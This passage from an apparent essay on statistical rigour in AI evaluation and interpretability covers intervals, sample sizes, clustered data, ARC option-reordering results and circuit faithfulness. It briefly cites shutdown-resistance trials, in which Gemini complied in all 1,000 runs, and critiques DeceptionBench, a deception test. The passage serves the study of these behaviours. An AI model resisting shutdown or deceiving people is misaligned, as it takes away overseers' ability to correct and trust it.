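Gpt-5.2's net score was 0.092, which is 0.066 lower than the other model's. If we treat the two results as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.10. With the same scores but only 200 pairs, it would run from about −0.01 to 0.14, which is too wide to show which model was better. The true interval may be narrower, because both models were tested on the same pairs and some of those pairs were probably hard for both.

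Smaller net scores take more pairs to detect. If a model gives different verdicts on the two versions in 20% of pairs, detecting a true net score of 3 points takes about 1,700 pairs, more than Cichoń and Dmitruk used for most of their models.

Rare behaviors need a different calculation. If a behavior never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Gemini complied in all 1,000 shutdown trials, which is compatible with resistance in up to about 0.3% of runs. Gupta and colleagues cite a study with more than 10,000 trials as a good example of measuring rare events.

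All these formulas assume that the examples are independent, but functions from one project often resemble each other. If m functions come from each project and their results have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent functions. With five functions per project and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 functions are worth about 560. Resampling whole projects instead of single functions gives a more honest interval.

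### Applying the standard to science questions

Mueller and colleagues also tested models on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with four options each. One question asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the right answer is "from its parents". The researchers changed the order of the options or the symbols beside them without changing the scientific content. The table shows accuracy on the easier questions when models could write any answer.

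| Model | Original | Options reordered | Numbers instead of letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 79% | 78% | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 73% | 73% | 66% | 26% |
| GPT-2 small | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's answers clearly vary with the right answer. The 95% interval for its accuracy on 1,188 questions is about 70% to 76%, while always choosing the same letter would get about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly. GPT-2 small fails this step, getting 23% even when the researchers considered only the four listed letters, so it has no ability on these questions that a circuit could explain.

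The claim that Qwen answers science questions using scientific knowledge needs more evidence. A suitable trivial classifier would use only the four answer options, much as the hypothesis-only classifiers used only one of two sentences. The questions have also been public since 2018, so they may have been in the models' training data.

The answer format may explain part of Qwen's fall to 26% with random letters, even though the fall looks like a failure of knowledge. On questions about colors, where the prompt contains the answer, the same change reduced Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 52%. That test had only 50 questions, but the fall is too large to be chance. Qwen evidently has trouble with unfamiliar letters even when it needs no science. Scoring only the four listed letters would help separate this trouble from a lack of knowledge.

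Llama is a better subject for a circuit study because its accuracy stays high under all of these changes. Mueller and colleagues also compared the circuits their methods found with random ones, measuring the average distance from perfect faithfulness (0 is best) across circuits of different sizes. For Llama on the easier questions, the best method scored 0.11 and random circuits scored 0.74, so its circuits capture much more of the model's behavior than random ones do.

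However, the contrasting inputs for the science questions changed only the order of the answer options or their symbols, because the questions' content was too varied to change systematically. Components that store facts about tigers, say, could have similar activity in both versions, so patching would miss them. A circuit found this way would explain how Llama selects the symbol for an answer, but calling it a "science circuit" would require contrasts in which the science changes. Mueller and colleagues are careful about this, and the algorithm they test in their other track starts from the position of the right option and leaves open how the model works it out.

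### What does strictness cost?

Most of these checks take little computing. Weissberg and colleagues trained their metrics classifier in ten minutes on four processor cores, while each of their language models needed a specialized graphics processor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates that several of its null models need no more than one run of the network per input. Ablating 99 random sets of neurons on all 472 functions in the Gemma study would take about 47,000 runs of a small model, which is not many by current standards.

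Checking labels costs more, but a sample is often enough. Zhang and Chen's AI agent cost about $1.70 per function, so checking a sample of 300 functions would cost roughly $500. People would also need time to check the agent's decisions.

The time needed to repeat a slow circuit search is a more serious problem. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week, and a one-week search would take 21 weeks if it were also run on 20 random networks. Most research groups can't retrain a large model on scrambled code. They could retrain a smaller one, but the result might not hold for the larger model.

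Strict standards can also discourage exploration. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that demanding rigor too early stifles the work that shows which phenomena deserve study. They accept that exploratory studies have value and ask only that researchers label them as exploratory. This seems right, because the harm comes from presenting a hypothesis as a finding. But the label has to appear in the title and abstract, since many readers will read nothing else.

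Researchers can also complete a checklist without solving the problem it was meant to catch. DeceptionBench, a test of deception in language models, reports 97.1% agreement with human raters, which would satisfy a requirement to validate the scoring. But Gupta and colleagues examined its scenarios and found that 18% lacked the facts needed to determine the truth, so agreement with raters cannot show that the scores for those scenarios are correct.

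Someone can similarly satisfy a demand for a null model by using random weights, without ever testing the obvious shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its procedure does not stop researchers from choosing a task that favors their preferred explanation, although they must disclose the choice. Hu and colleagues say that researchers should reapply their principles as results come in and not treat them as a fixed checklist. The graded standard has the same weakness, because its most important step is choosing which trivial classifiers and controls to use, and no list can make that choice for a new task.

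### When is a lighter standard enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses, as well as studies of how well people understand explanations. A finding about components also needs less proof if it makes no claim about an ability.

Some behaviors are so clear that the early steps take minutes. On the name task, for example, GPT-2 small was almost always right, and the researchers' templates determined every answer, so nobody had to check the labels. The researchers still had to test the circuit separately.

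The standard also depends on what people will do with the result. A team deciding which functions to review first can use a model that relies on length, provided it does better than sorting the functions by length. The team still needs that baseline and an interval, because otherwise it could adopt a model that adds nothing.

People may also need to act on signs of danger before the evidence is strong. Gupta and colleagues cite the argument that demands for more evidence delayed regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They answer that preliminary evidence can justify monitoring, outside testing and incident reports, but researchers should still describe it as preliminary.
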